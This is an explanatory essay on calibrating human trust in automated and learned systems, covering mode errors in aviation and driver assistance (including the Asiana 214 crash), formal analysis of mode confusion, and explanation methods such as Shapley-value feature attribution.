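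The example treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they seldom are. A missed fracture may do more harm than an unnecessary second scan, so a clinic might accept a lower score to avoid missing fractures. Checking also takes effort. Lee and See mention Moray's argument that an operator who misses an occasional failure may still be monitoring in the best way, if more checking would take more effort than it was worth. A single accident therefore does not prove that someone relied on a machine too much. That depends on the results the same habits would produce over many cases.

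### How trust forms, falls and recovers

Trust begins before a person has any experience of the system. In *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) found that faith was important at the start, when operators of a simulated process plant had a written description of what the automation was for but no history to judge it by. Muir had expected faith to come last, as it often does between people, after predictable behaviour and then a sense that the other is dependable. Lee and See concluded that trust has no fixed stages and grows from whatever information people have, which may be the system's performance, an understanding of how it works, a statement of its purpose or even gossip. In one study they cite, false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but a rumour that the alarms were more accurate than they were removed the effect.

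People then adjust their trust as they watch the system work, and reliance affects how much they see. Someone can check a target-spotting aid against the raw picture without following its advice, but an operator who runs a pump by hand learns nothing about how the automatic controller would have run it. Small differences in initial trust can therefore grow, because an operator who tries the controller and sees it work comes to trust it, while one who stays with manual control never learns whether it works.

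Failures lower trust, and according to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) they affect it much more than successes do. In an experiment by Lee and Moray (1992), participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could control each of its two pumps and its heater by hand or leave it to the automation. After ten practice trials they completed 50 more over three days, and a pump failed to respond properly on trials 26 and 40. Trust fell and then recovered, but neither change was immediate.

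Lee and Moray described the pattern with a first-order differential equation. In the simplest such equation, trust moves toward the level that the system's performance supports by a fixed share of the remaining gap on each trial. If that share is a fifth, about a third of the original gap remains after five trials. Trust therefore lags behind capability, and a person can be miscalibrated for some time after every change in capability, even when they have seen all the evidence.

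Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. A small fault with unpredictable results can damage trust more than a large, constant error, because people can learn to work around a constant error. Trust gradually returns after a fault is repaired, but if the fault remains, trust keeps falling until operators understand it and can allow for it. Recovery may be incomplete, and Lee and See suggest this is partly because operators who have switched to manual control no longer see the automation working.

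*Trust repair* means attempting to restore trust after a failure, usually by explaining or correcting the error. For calibration, repair is useful only up to the level of trust that the system's abilities justify. An apology that restores full trust in a machine that still has the same fault creates over-reliance.

### Why learned systems make this harder

Much of this evidence comes from simulated plants in which a pump either worked or did not. Chiou and Lee revisited the subject in *Trusting Automation* (2023), partly because automation was becoming more capable. Systems that learn add further difficulties.

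The accuracy of learning-enabled systems varies in ways that users cannot easily predict. Suppose that a diagnostic aid is right on 95 per cent of cases of common diseases and 60 per cent of cases of rare ones, and that six cases in seven are common. A doctor who trusts it according to its overall accuracy of 90 per cent trusts it slightly too little for common diseases and far too much for rare ones. In the pasteurisation experiments, a fault in one controller did not reduce trust in the others, so people can trust one component and not another. But a plant operator can see which pump has failed, while a neural network's user may see nothing on the screen that distinguishes the cases it handles well from those it handles badly.

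After an update, a user's trust may still reflect the old version. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* notes that people are more sensitive to moderate or large differences in reliability than to small ones, so they may miss a gradual decline. Conversely, Lee and See report that people who first encounter a system when it is unreliable continue to trust and use it less after it improves.

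The most dangerous failures may be too rare for drivers to learn about from experience. If a driver-assistance system makes a dangerous error on one trip in 1,000, about 61 per cent of drivers will see no such error in their first 500 trips, so their experience will be the same as that of drivers whose systems never fail. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, 500 trips without a dangerous error cannot rule out an error rate as high as one in 170. Drivers who trust the system more after each trip without an error are responding sensibly to what they have seen, but their experience is too limited to justify that trust.

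When a rare failure does occur, users may go from trusting the system too much to trusting it too little. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* that a single unexplained lunge by a robot may affect trust more than many normal trials. They distinguish trust from trustworthiness, a property of the robot in a given setting, and want evaluators to report rare and extreme behaviour. Users could learn from such reports about behaviour they are unlikely to see themselves.

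### Adjusting trust while the system runs

Training and manuals set users' expectations before they start using a system. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* starts from the observation that an AI system's reliability changes during use and that users often fail to adjust their trust. Designers have therefore looked for ways to correct users' trust while they work with the system.

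One simple method is to show people how reliable each source of information is. Montgomery and Sorkin (1996) varied the brightness of information according to the reliability of its source, and participants gave more weight to the reliable sources. Displaying a learned system's own confidence applies the same principle. Another simple method is to hand a task back to the person from time to time. In one flight simulation, ten minutes of manual work substantially improved people's later detection of automation failures.

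A more ambitious approach is to estimate the person's trust and the machine's trustworthiness separately, compare them and intervene when they diverge. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (*CRIDIT*, 2026) built a test system of this kind around a chatbot. Fifteen people each worked on one of three kinds of task (hiring, corporate finance or law), and the researchers logged 144 steps. A hidden observer planted flaws in some of the chatbot's answers and added instructions to improve others.

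CRiDiT's machine score runs from 0 to 1 and changes when the observer records an event. The software uses Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for combining uncertain evidence, to divide a total weight of 1 between "trustworthy", "untrustworthy" and "could be either". The score is the weight on "trustworthy" plus half the weight on "could be either". The rule for combining conflicting evidence is designed so that a serious failure does not disappear among many successes.

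The human score starts from a questionnaire. After each answer, participants accept or reject it and rate their own confidence, the reliability and predictability of the result, and how critical the task is. The decision to accept or reject makes up about 85 per cent of the weight in the update, and the ratings make up the rest. Much of the score is therefore what Lee and See call reliance, although Ding and colleagues call it an estimate of trust.

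If the human score is higher than the machine score by more than a threshold of 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task, the software classes the person as trusting too much and displays a reminder to check the output. If the machine score is higher by more than that threshold, it classes the person as trusting too little and displays an assurance that the system generally performs well. The observer can also instruct the chatbot to correct its answer, add an explanation or state its limits.

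One participant in the legal task shows how the loop works. The observer planted a flaw, and the machine score fell from 0.730 to 0.492 while the human score stayed at 0.876, so the software registered a large excess of trust. When the participant reacted to the flawed answer at the next step, the human score fell to 0.650. But the machine score changes before the participant sees the answer and the human score changes only afterwards, so the software would at first register a gap between the two even for someone who spotted every flaw.

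The wider results mostly reflect the study's design. All fifteen sessions began with the participant classed as trusting too little, because the machine score started at 0.925, the language model's result on a general knowledge test, while the questionnaire scores averaged 0.658. Of the 144 steps, 103 met the thresholds for intervention. The researchers had made the legal task the most sensitive because its stakes were highest, yet it produced the lowest share of interventions.

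The standard warnings had little effect. When a warning appeared alone while people trusted the machine too much, the human score stayed the same on 21 of 26 steps. Corrections given when people trusted too much narrowed the gap between the human and machine scores on all six occasions, compared with one in four for explanations that added background. But the gap narrowed because the machine score rose, since the observer recorded each correction as evidence in the machine's favour. On three of the six occasions, the human score rose too.

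If a correction fixes the answer, a higher machine score is reasonable. But the correction does not make the person better at spotting the next flaw, and a car usually cannot offer a second attempt. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their design lacks an action that reliably lowers trust when it is too high. They propose that future versions track the evidence behind each score, so that the software can determine whether the person or the machine needs to change.

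The study had fifteen participants and only a handful of examples of each intervention, so it cannot show what works for users in general. The observer also chose when to step in, and eight of the 21 interventions came soon after a fall in the human score, so the study cannot separate their effect from whatever was already happening. The researchers picked the starting weights by judgement and have not shown that the two scores are comparable. They present the study as a test of the software and say that it cannot establish cause and effect. Neither score measures the result that matters for safety, which is whether people accept fewer wrong answers and keep accepting right ones.

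### Is trust too vague to engineer?

CRiDiT's difficulties give some support to engineers who doubt that trust is precise enough to design around. Lee and See found that researchers had variously defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to act and a state of vulnerability, and chose to define it as an attitude. Their definition has not ended the confusion. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) lists "appropriate", "warranted" and "justified" trust among its keywords. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026) defines trust as a quantity inside a humanoid robot, equal to 1 minus the estimated probability of an accident, so a robot can have "calibrated trust" with no person present.

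Researchers also disagree about how to tell whether trust matches capability. *Trust in automated vehicles* argues for judging the balance between the two rather than measuring it objectively, because judgment reveals more about how and why people use automation. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* asked users whether they thought their trust matched the system's performance, because the researchers had not measured that performance. An overconfident user could therefore score very well even if their trust did not match what the system can do.

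A more basic objection is to the idea of a right amount of trust. *Between map and maze* found that 11 of 82 publications on AI in healthcare refer to overtrust or undertrust, and points out that these terms imply a universal standard for how much trust a system should receive. A hospital and a patient may weigh a missed diagnosis differently, so they could want different levels of caution from the same doctor. But this shows only that someone has to decide how bad each kind of error is, and once they have, some ways of relying on the system are plainly better than others.

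Engineers can measure reliance without settling what trust is, which is the strongest reply to the charge of vagueness. If engineers know the correct answers, they can count how many wrong outputs people accept and how many right ones people reject, and set a limit for each. A safety case can use these figures, though people may behave differently outside the study.

Researchers need more cases to measure over-reliance when failures are rare. To estimate an over-reliance rate of about 70 per cent to within ten percentage points, they need roughly 80 wrong outputs. The aid in the example would produce those in 800 cases, but a system that errs once in 1,000 would take 80,000. Researchers can plant errors to save time, though people who see errors often may become more careful than they would be in ordinary use.

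Trust still helps explain the counts and predict how they will change. Lee and Moray's time-series model accounted for 60 to 86 per cent of the variation in operators' overall patterns of reliance. Some of this success may come from operators' tendency to carry on as they had before.

The San Antonio crash shows why it is useful to measure both reliance and trust. The driver's few short glances at the road are a measure of reliance, and they are enough to show that he relied on the car too much. But investigators choosing between better training, a different display and a stricter gaze monitor would also need to know whether he believed the car would stop or was absorbed in finding a charging station.

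## The case for keeping people aware of the system's mode

A driver can trust a car about the right amount and still be wrong about what it is doing. Cognitive engineers, who study how people think while they work with machines, attribute many accidents to such mistakes, and some formal-methods researchers agree. They want machines to have few modes, to show clearly which mode is active, and to change modes only in ways the operator can predict.

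The evidence for keeping people aware of the system's mode comes mainly from aviation. The psychologist Earl Wiener liked to say that pilots of highly automated aircraft most often ask what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. Sarter and Woods (1995) added a fourth question in their title, *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* They argue that the person in charge of a flexible machine has to know more about how it works and keep track of which mode is active. The ATA, a US airline association, also called for carriers or pilots to act soon against "commonly occurring" mode errors (quoted in Flight Safety Foundation, 2008).

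### Mode errors and automation surprises

A user makes a *mode error* by taking an action that suits one mode while the machine is in another. In *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, Andre and Degani (1997) give the example of a remote control that works both a television and a video recorder. Someone watching a film presses "mute" when the phone rings, and nothing happens because the remote is still set to the recorder. The remote doesn't show its setting, so the user has to remember which button they pressed last.

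*Automation surprise* is a looser term for any occasion when a machine does something its operator did not expect. A mode error often leads to one, but so can a mode change that the operator did not make. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, see such changes as an important difference between simple devices and advanced automation. A simple device changes mode only when someone presses a button, so people's errors come from something they did. An airliner's autopilot may also change mode when it reaches a chosen altitude, or to keep the aircraft within safe limits, so pilots can also err by failing to step in.

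Degani, Shafto and Kirlik (1999), in *Modes in Human-Machine Systems*, took on the task of defining and classifying modes. For present purposes it helps to separate modes by what they change:

- *How the machine reads or shows information.* In one airliner, pilots entered a descent of 2,500 feet a minute and a descent angle of 2.5 degrees on the same display, where the two looked almost alike. Endsley lists a 1992 Airbus crash at Strasbourg as a possible case of this error.
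- *What a function does.* An autothrottle, which moves an aircraft's thrust levers, may hold a chosen speed in one mode and deliver a set amount of thrust in another.
- *How the person and the machine share the task.* BlueCruise's hands-free and hands-required modes differ in this way.

A single control can also have different effects at different times. Sarter and Woods describe an Airbus A320 that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore after its pilot unknowingly put it into a mode called Open Descent. The engines went to idle, and the autopilot held the chosen speed by descending steeply. Pilots could select this mode in three ways, one of which was to enter a lower altitude while the aircraft was levelling off at the previously selected one. The Bangalore pilot probably did not realise that he was within 200 feet of the previously selected altitude, where entering a lower one had a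 different result. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact.

Sarter and Woods tested how well pilots follow such changes by having twenty airline pilots fly a simulated trip with several planned disturbances. When the pilots had to abandon a take-off, 65 per cent did not know that the autothrottle was controlling the thrust, so they did not disconnect it. Only four of the twenty handled the automation entirely correctly, and one of those four said he was just following the procedure. Later, air traffic control told the pilots to leave an automatic approach quickly to avoid a collision. Fourteen thought at least one inappropriate way of doing so would work.

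Some of the pilots who had made mistakes during the take-off could describe the active modes afterwards. They had the knowledge but had not used it in time, which suggests a more detailed manual would not have been enough. The researchers chose situations likely to expose gaps, so the percentages do not show how often pilots lose track of the active mode on an ordinary flight.

### Asiana flight 214

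One of the best-documented cases involves no learned component. On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 from Seoul hit a seawall short of a runway at San Francisco in clear weather, and three of the 307 people on board died. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) traces the plane's loss of speed to a mode change that nobody in the cockpit noticed. Albright reprints the agency's second-by-second account in *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214*.

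The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was new to the 777, with an instructor beside him. Five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was about 400 feet too high. The pilot had already set the autopilot's target altitude to 3,000 feet, the height the aircraft would climb to if the crew had to abandon the landing. He then selected a mode called "flight level change", apparently to descend faster. In this mode the autopilot flies to the target altitude, which was above the aircraft, so the aircraft began to climb.

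The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into Hold mode, in which it leaves the levers where they are. He believed the autothrottle was still controlling the speed, and he set a target of 137 knots.

| Seconds before impact | What happened | Autothrottle mode | Speed in knots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | Pilot selects flight level change | Speed, then Thrust | 172 |
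| 81 | Pilot disconnects the autopilot and pulls the levers back | Thrust, then Hold four seconds later | 169 |
| 35 | Aircraft passes 500 feet | Hold | 137 |
| 19 | Aircraft passes 219 feet | Hold | 122 |
| 11 | Low-speed alert sounds at 124 feet | Hold | 114 |
| 7 | Instructor pushes the levers forward | Hold, then Thrust | 110 |
| 3 | Speed reaches its lowest point | Thrust | 103 |

Both pilots' displays showed the word "Hold", inside a green box for the first ten seconds. None of the three crew members in the cockpit remembered seeing the change. At about 200 feet, the instructor noticed the speed was low and thought the autothrottle might not be working.

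The crew nearly corrected the error by accident. Each pilot had a flight director, a display that shows how to steer. The airline's informal practice on such approaches was to switch both off and then turn the instructor's back on. According to the NTSB's investigation slides, *Operational Factors*, having both off at once would have returned the autothrottle to Speed mode. But the instructor switched off only the other pilot's flight director. Boeing's manuals did not mention this way of resetting the autothrottle.

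Roger Cox, the investigator in charge of operational factors, writes that Hold mode exists so that pilots can adjust the thrust briefly by moving the levers. On older models, they had to disengage the autothrottle first. AIN's *Asiana 214* reports that Cox told the NTSB's board the same logic had been on all wide-body Boeings since the early 1980s. The software worked as designed, but its behaviour was hard to predict. Informa Markets points out that the autothrottle's wake-up feature would add thrust if the aircraft became too slow while the autothrottle was disconnected, but not while it was connected and in Hold. The pilot had seen this feature in a simulator.

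Other pilots also misunderstood the autothrottle. When investigators asked four Asiana instructors about similar situations, two correctly predicted that it would stay in Hold, one wrongly expected it to move the levers forward again, and one did not know. According to FlightGlobal, a government test pilot flying the similar 787 did not understand the feature either.

Besides the mode error, the NTSB's statement of probable cause includes the badly managed descent, poor monitoring of the speed and the late decision to abandon the landing. The NTSB also listed as a contributing factor the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training described inadequately, making mode error more likely. The crew were tired, and the airline's rules required them to abandon the approach at 500 feet regardless of mode. Their belief that the autothrottle would protect them helps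 explain why they did not watch the speed more closely.

### Finding mode confusion by analysis

Investigators reconstructed the Asiana pilot's belief after the crash, but formal-methods researchers want to find such misunderstandings while a machine is still being designed. They describe the machine as a set of states, with rules for how each event changes its state. They describe the user's beliefs in the same way, run both descriptions on the same events, and look for points where they differ. The computer scientist John Rushby has worked on this approach, as have Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann. An aircraft manufacturer provided extensive simulator time for building and checking the models in Degani, Heymann and colleagues (2000), *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction*.

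Degani had experienced this problem while driving. One rainy night, he set his cruise control to 40 miles an hour in slow traffic. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at about 60 for some ten miles, by which time he had forgotten that cruise control was on. He took his exit, lifted his foot and let the car slow down. When his speed fell just below 40, cruise control started to drive the car again, and he lost control as it sped into a junction, which was luckily empty.

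Andre and Degani show that even a driver who understood the system perfectly could not have worked out what the car would do when he lifted his foot, unless he remembered what he had pressed. The switches and dashboard looked the same whether cruise control was merely switched on or was waiting to resume at 40.

An invented driver-assistance system with four states illustrates the comparison. In Off, the driver does everything. In Cruise, the car controls the speed and the driver steers. In Centring, the car also keeps itself in the lane. If the camera software stops finding lane lines, the car enters Waiting, in which it still controls the speed but the driver has to steer until the software finds the lines again. The driver uses the lane button only where the lines are visible.

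| Event | From Off | From Cruise | From Centring | From Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver presses cruise button | Cruise | Off | Off | Off |
| Driver presses lane button | Off | Centring | Cruise | Cruise |
| Software loses lane lines | Off | Cruise | Waiting | Waiting |
| Software finds lane lines | Off | Cruise | Centring | Centring |
| Driver brakes | Off | Off | Off | Off |

Suppose a driver has never heard of the Waiting state. His mental model has only the other three states, and he believes that Centring continues until he presses a button or brakes. The car gives no signal when the lines disappear.

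The analyst starts with both the car and the belief in Off, tries all five events, and writes down any new pair of states. She then does the same from each new pair:

1. From Off and Off, the cruise button leads to Cruise and Cruise.
2. From there, the lane button leads to Centring and Centring.
3. From there, losing the lines puts the car in Waiting while the driver still believes it is in Centring.
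4. From that pair, every event leads to a pair already on the list or changes nothing, so the search ends.

The search finds four pairs, one of which is dangerous. In that pair, the car is travelling at its set speed and the driver thinks it is steering, but neither the car nor the driver is steering. If the software finds the lines again in time, the car returns to Centring and the disagreement disappears. The driver may never learn that the car stopped steering, so his model of the system stays wrong.

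An event *e* moves the machine from state *m* to *f*(*m*, *e*) and the driver's belief about that state from *b* to *g*(*b*, *o*), where *o* is what the driver can perceive. If *D* gives the driver's duties in each state, the design passes when *D*(*m*) = *D*(*b*) for every pair (*m*, *b*) the search can reach. The test compares duties rather than states because some mistakes about the state are harmless. For example, a driver who mistakes Waiting mode for Cruise mode still knows that he has to steer.

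The same method lets a designer test remedies. If the driver learns about Waiting from the manual but the car still gives no signal, he cannot tell Waiting from Centring, the same problem as in Degani's cruise control. A chime at every drop-out removes the dangerous pair if he hears it and knows what it means, but the pair returns if the analyst allows for a missed chime.

The Asiana error has the same structure. The pilot believed the autothrottle had only one state when switched on, in which it kept the chosen speed. It actually had several, and when he pulled back the levers, it changed to Hold without his realizing.

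An analysis of this kind shows that a disagreement can occur but not how often it will. It also depends on how the analyst describes the user. The description can come from the training material, but real users may believe something else, and they may differ from one another. Size is another difficulty, since ten functions with four states each have more than a million combinations, which a computer can search but no driver could learn.

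### What changes when the machine has learned

The rules in the table are fixed, and everyone can read them. A learned component makes this picture less certain in four ways.

The boundary of the operational domain may depend on a component that makes mistakes. The National Academies describe a system meant only for motorways in daylight and good weather, which could use satellite positioning to check the road and a camera to check for fog. Ideally it would not operate outside these conditions. But a fog detector trained on examples will sometimes be wrong, so the system will sometimes operate in fog or fail to operate in clear weather.

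Suppose a car leaves its operational domain on one trip in 50. Its detector notices 95 per cent of these exits, but also falsely reports an exit on 2 per cent of the other trips. Over 10,000 trips, the car will hand back control correctly 190 times and needlessly 196 times. About half of the handovers will therefore seem to have no cause, which makes it hard for drivers to learn when to expect one.

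On the ten remaining trips, the car will carry on outside its domain. The display will correctly show that Centring is on, and the driver will know this. But he may also believe that the system would have switched itself off if it could not handle the fog, and wrongly take its staying on as evidence that the fog does not matter.

The system's competence can also vary within a single mode. The National Academies show pictures of stop signs in ordinary and extreme conditions, and note that a system trained on the ordinary ones would have difficulty with the others. In another example, a robot that had learned to pick up objects succeeded far less often after changes to the scene or the shape of its gripper. A display would not show a new mode in either example.

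Some behaviour depends on the machine's uncertainty, which in effect gives it an extra, unnamed mode. The committee thinks that a vehicle should slow down if it cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, and move closer for a better look. This is sensible, but the braking will seem needless to a driver who can see that the object is a plastic bag. Pagliarani and colleagues describe a similar problem with robots, whose hesitation may mean caution, giving way, replanning or failure.

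Updates can change how a mode behaves while its name stays the same. Suppose an earlier version of the four-state car waited for the driver to press the lane button before it resumed steering, and the updated version resumes by itself. A driver who learned the earlier version will think that he alone is steering when the car begins to turn the wheel. An analyst can find this mismatch by comparing the new machine with the old mental model, but only if she knows what drivers learned from the old version. She would also have to repeat the comparison after every update.

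Much of the analysis still works if engineers write the rules for switching modes by hand. They can leave out the neural network's inner workings and assume that the camera software may report anything at any time. The search of the four-state car already did this, since it never assumed that the software was right about the lane lines. If every reported loss of the lines triggers a chime, it will still do so after retraining, as long as the switching rules stay the same.

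The search helps much less when the software fails to report a problem, because no change of mode occurs. An analyst can split Centring into two states, one inside the operational domain and one outside it. She will immediately see that the driver can mistake one for the other, and that no display fed by the same detector can prevent this. She then needs an error rate, which has to come from testing. The National Academies do not expect better detection of unfamiliar inputs to remove the problem, because a network may not represent the feature that makes a new object different.

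### What drivers know about the mode

An analyst also needs evidence about real drivers' beliefs, which are hard to measure. Sarter and Woods compare three methods:

- *Asking people how aware they were.* Those who lost track of the mode often do not realise it, and may need to see a recording before they accept it.
- *Stopping a simulator and asking about the situation.* The questions themselves tell people what to pay attention to.
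- *Planting an event that an aware person would respond to.* This disturbs people less, but someone may respond correctly for the wrong reason, so researchers still have to interview them afterwards.

A study of the four-state car could use the last method. Researchers could make Centring disengage before a bend, vary the signal drivers receive, and record how many put their hands on the wheel before the car left its lane. They would then need to ask drivers which mode they thought was active, because some might have grabbed the wheel only when they saw the car drifting.

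In a small example from real driving, the San Antonio driver responded promptly to BlueCruise's requests to put his hands on the wheel. He may have known the mode, or he may have simply obeyed the requests. Degani's cruise control changed from waiting to driving without any request, which surprised him. These two cases involve different drivers and cars, so they cannot establish that the requests made the difference, and neither gives a rate of mode confusion that a safety case could use.

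Results from pilots can't replace research on drivers, because pilots train for each type of aircraft and usually have a colleague to check what they do, while drivers may never open the manual. Drivers do, however, have far fewer modes to track than airline pilots. Surveys that ask owners whether they treat their cars as self-driving don't measure mode awareness, since a driver can know which mode is active and still overestimate what it can do.

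### Remedies and the problem of false alarms

Sarter and Woods's most direct advice is to reduce the number and complexity of modes. *Modes*, from the design book *The Humane Interface*, describes removing modes altogether as an underused tactic. But designers face pressure to add modes, because customers want different functions and the most efficient setting varies with the circumstances. Removing a mode can also replace one danger with another. If the four-state car switched off completely when it lost the lane lines, its driver would feel it slow down and might look up, but a car slowing in a motorway lane is a hazard to the traffic behind.

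After the Asiana crash, the NTSB wanted both simpler automation and better training. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the board asked the Federal Aviation Administration to review how the 777 controls its speed and to use the results to help manufacturers make such systems more intuitive. The airline went further, arguing that the autothrottle should have maintained the proper speed even in Hold, according to Claims Journal (2014). It also wanted a warning sound, and noted that American and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem.

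Displays are the easiest remedy to add, but the Asiana crew missed one that was working correctly. A mode label helps only if people look at it and know what it implies. Sarter and Woods suggest displays that show what the automation has been doing and what it will do next if nothing changes. That prediction has to allow for events outside the machine, which is difficult even when the automation follows fixed rules. A car's camera software may lose the lane lines at the next patch of worn paint, so the display would often have to show that the car's next action is uncertain.

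Sound and touch can reach someone who is looking elsewhere. A vibrating steering wheel would also draw attention to where the driver's hands should be. Jalaeian and colleagues recommend using several senses so that signals do not mask each other, and giving each important signal a unique quality. They also warn that too many signals can hide the relevant ones.

Driver monitoring detects some consequences of mode confusion. Cameras and sensors can detect where a driver is looking and whether he is holding the wheel, but not which mode he believes the car is in. In the four-state car, a driver who watched the road with his hands in his lap would pass a gaze check even as the car drifted out of its lane. A hands-on-wheel sensor would detect the problem if it took account of the mode, since the same posture is acceptable in Centring and dangerous in Waiting.

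Designers can also block actions that do not fit the mode, or require everyone involved to agree to a mode change before it happens. Blocking requires the machine to infer what the person intended, and Sarter and Woods warn that a machine that is often wrong about this will interrupt at bad moments. Requiring agreement keeps people informed, but it takes up some of the effort that automation should save. It also helps little when a car's software can no longer detect the lane lines, because the car cannot keep steering whether or not the driver agrees.

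The main objection to alerts is that people learn to ignore them if most don't matter. This is a serious problem for learned systems, whose detectors report many changes that have not happened. Making a detector less sensitive reduces needless drop-outs, but it also makes the detector miss more real changes. In the invented example above, the needless drop-outs still need an alert because the car really has stopped steering, and a quieter chime would make them more dangerous. A better detector would reduce their number.

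The timing of alerts is as important as their number. The Asiana aircraft had a low-speed alert, but its designers had meant it for cruising at altitude. By the time it sounded, the crew had almost no chance of climbing away. The NTSB called for alerts that account for height and engine response time. Such an alert might sound earlier on a low approach without sounding more often at altitude.

A car could use context similarly and sound the chime only when a mode change gives the driver a task he isn't already doing. If his hands were already on the wheel when Centring dropped out, an icon would be enough. This would spare attentive drivers most of the noise, but they might not notice how often the system drops out. Even a driver who hears every chime learns only that he has to steer, not why the software lost the lane lines or whether it is likely to lose them again at the next bend.

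## The case for explaining what the system does

A driver who takes the wheel after a warning chime still doesn't know why the car stopped steering. Researchers in explainable AI and many safety engineers think the driver, or someone else, should be able to find out. They argue that people cannot correct a system, contest its decisions or rely on it sensibly unless they can see the reasons for what it does.

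SafeTRANS's *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023) identifies the lack of insight into learned components as a key obstacle to using them where lives are at stake. It asks how anyone could "possibly challenge decisions of an AI based component" without seeing the reasons for them. Its contributors include engineers from Bosch, Siemens and Volkswagen, and German researchers in AI and formal methods.

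Engineers who discover that a classifier has been using snow to recognise bears can collect pictures of bears without snow. If they knew only that it failed on certain pictures, they would have to guess how to fix it. A patient can dispute a stated reason, for instance by pointing out that the hospital has his age wrong, but can do little with a verdict alone. Reasons might also help users tell a system's right answers from its wrong ones, which is the central problem of trust calibration. If a diagnostic aid marks the spot where it finds a fracture, and the doctor sees that the spot is a fold in the patient's gown, she can reject the answer without knowing the aid's error rate.

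Not every system needs to explain what it does. The organisers of a 2019 National Academies panel on explainable AI mentioned successful programs whose algorithms were opaque to users but which gave them enough context to judge the proposed solution themselves. A pilot can check a suggested route against the fuel and the weather without knowing how the software found it. The case for explanation is stronger when the answer is hard to check directly, as with a diagnosis that a laboratory won't confirm until the following week.

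### Who needs to know what

The panel's organisers also pointed out that people may need different explanations when debugging a system, learning to use it, deciding in the moment whether to trust it, and working out afterwards why it failed. People have far more time for an explanation in some of these situations than in others.

| Person | Typical question | Time available | Form that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
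| Engineer before release | Has the component learned a false correlation? | Days to months | Feature attribution over many cases, and tests with altered inputs |
| Operator | What is it doing, what will it do next, and can it cope? | Seconds | A continuous display and a few distinct warnings |
| Clinician | Why this diagnosis and not the one I expected? | Minutes | Contrasts, similar cases and known weaknesses |
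| Accident investigator | What did the system detect, and which part or decision failed? | Months or years | Time-stamped records, and the software version for re-running them |
| Injured person | Who could have prevented this, and can I dispute their account? | Months or years | A plain account, with evidence that an independent expert can check |

The 2025 National Academies committee recommends that engineers combine explanation methods with tests that alter backgrounds and other irrelevant details to see whether the system's answer changes.

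Endsley, a member of the 2019 panel, doubted that such methods would help operators. She called them incomplete, too slow for real-time use, and often vague and too complicated. An operator with seconds to act has no time to study a heat map. SafeTRANS distinguishes explanations of the form "happens because" from "happens unless" and "best avoided by". The last would probably be the most useful to such an operator, because it includes an action to take.

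Clinicians have more time, but they don't necessarily want an account of the software's reasoning. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, interviewed a designer of a clinical decision aid who said that doctors disliked being told, in effect, "this is how I do it, take it or leave it". They already knew how to choose a treatment and wanted help with everything around the choice. Another designer reported that doctors cared most about not having their work interrupted, so even a good explanation has a drawback if it interrupts them.

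Investigators depend on what the machine recorded at the time. No explanation method can make up for missing data, such as the San Antonio car's lost record of how its sensors interpreted the Honda.

The Honda driver's family might want to know who was responsible. According to SafeTRANS, reliably separating human responsibility from the system's after the event is an unsolved problem. Explaining the neural network alone would not be enough, because it would leave out Ford's decision about when the cruise control should ignore a stationary car.

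### Five kinds of explanation

A learned system that reads chest X-rays could offer the first four of these, and a car the fifth.

- *Feature attribution* gives each part of the input a share of the credit for the output. The aid shades the patch of lung that did most to raise its score for pneumonia.
- *Similar training cases* let the user reason by analogy. The aid shows three earlier X-rays that it treats as close to this one, with the diagnosis in each. One of the IBM designers said that analysts of natural resources already worked from such comparisons.
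- *Contrastive explanation* answers "why this and not that?" The aid reports that it chose pneumonia over heart failure because the shadow is on one side only, and that matching shadows on both sides would have reversed its choice.
- *Stated limits of competence* describe where the system does badly. The aid warns that its training data included few children and that it misses more disease in them.
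- *Displays of perception and intention* show what the system has detected and what it is about to do. A car draws a box for each vehicle it has found and a line for the path it plans to take.

The first three explain a particular output, so researchers call them local explanations. A statement of limits is global because it describes the system's behaviour in general. Hoffman, a psychologist on the 2019 panel, observed that most machine-generated explanations were local, answering "Why did it decide that?" but not "How does it work?"

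### How feature attribution works

Suppose an engineer gives the bear classifier a photograph of a bear in snow, and it returns a score of 0.96 for "bear" (an invented figure). She then covers the animal, the background, or both with plain grey.

| Parts visible | Score for "bear" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 |
| Animal only | 0.60 |
| Background only | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.96 |

Together the two parts raise the score by 0.46, and the engineer wants to know how much each one contributes. The easiest method is to cover one part at a time and note how far the score falls. It falls by 0.36 with the background covered and by 0.16 with the animal covered. These add up to 0.52, more than the combined effect of 0.46, because in this classifier each part has a larger effect when the other is visible.

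*Shapley values*, which come from game theory, solve this by averaging over every order in which the parts could appear:

1. If the background appears first, it raises the score from 0.50 to 0.80, a gain of 0.30. The animal then adds 0.16.
2. If the animal appears first, it adds 0.10, and the background then adds 0.36.
3. The background's average is (0.30 + 0.36) / 2 = 0.33, and the animal's is (0.16 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.13. The total is 0.46, as it should be.

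If *v*(*S*) is the score when only the parts in the set *S* are visible, the credit for part *i* is the average of *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) over all orders of the parts, where *S* contains the parts that come before *i* in each order. The exact calculation requires four scores for two parts and more than a million for twenty, so software usually estimates the average from a sample.

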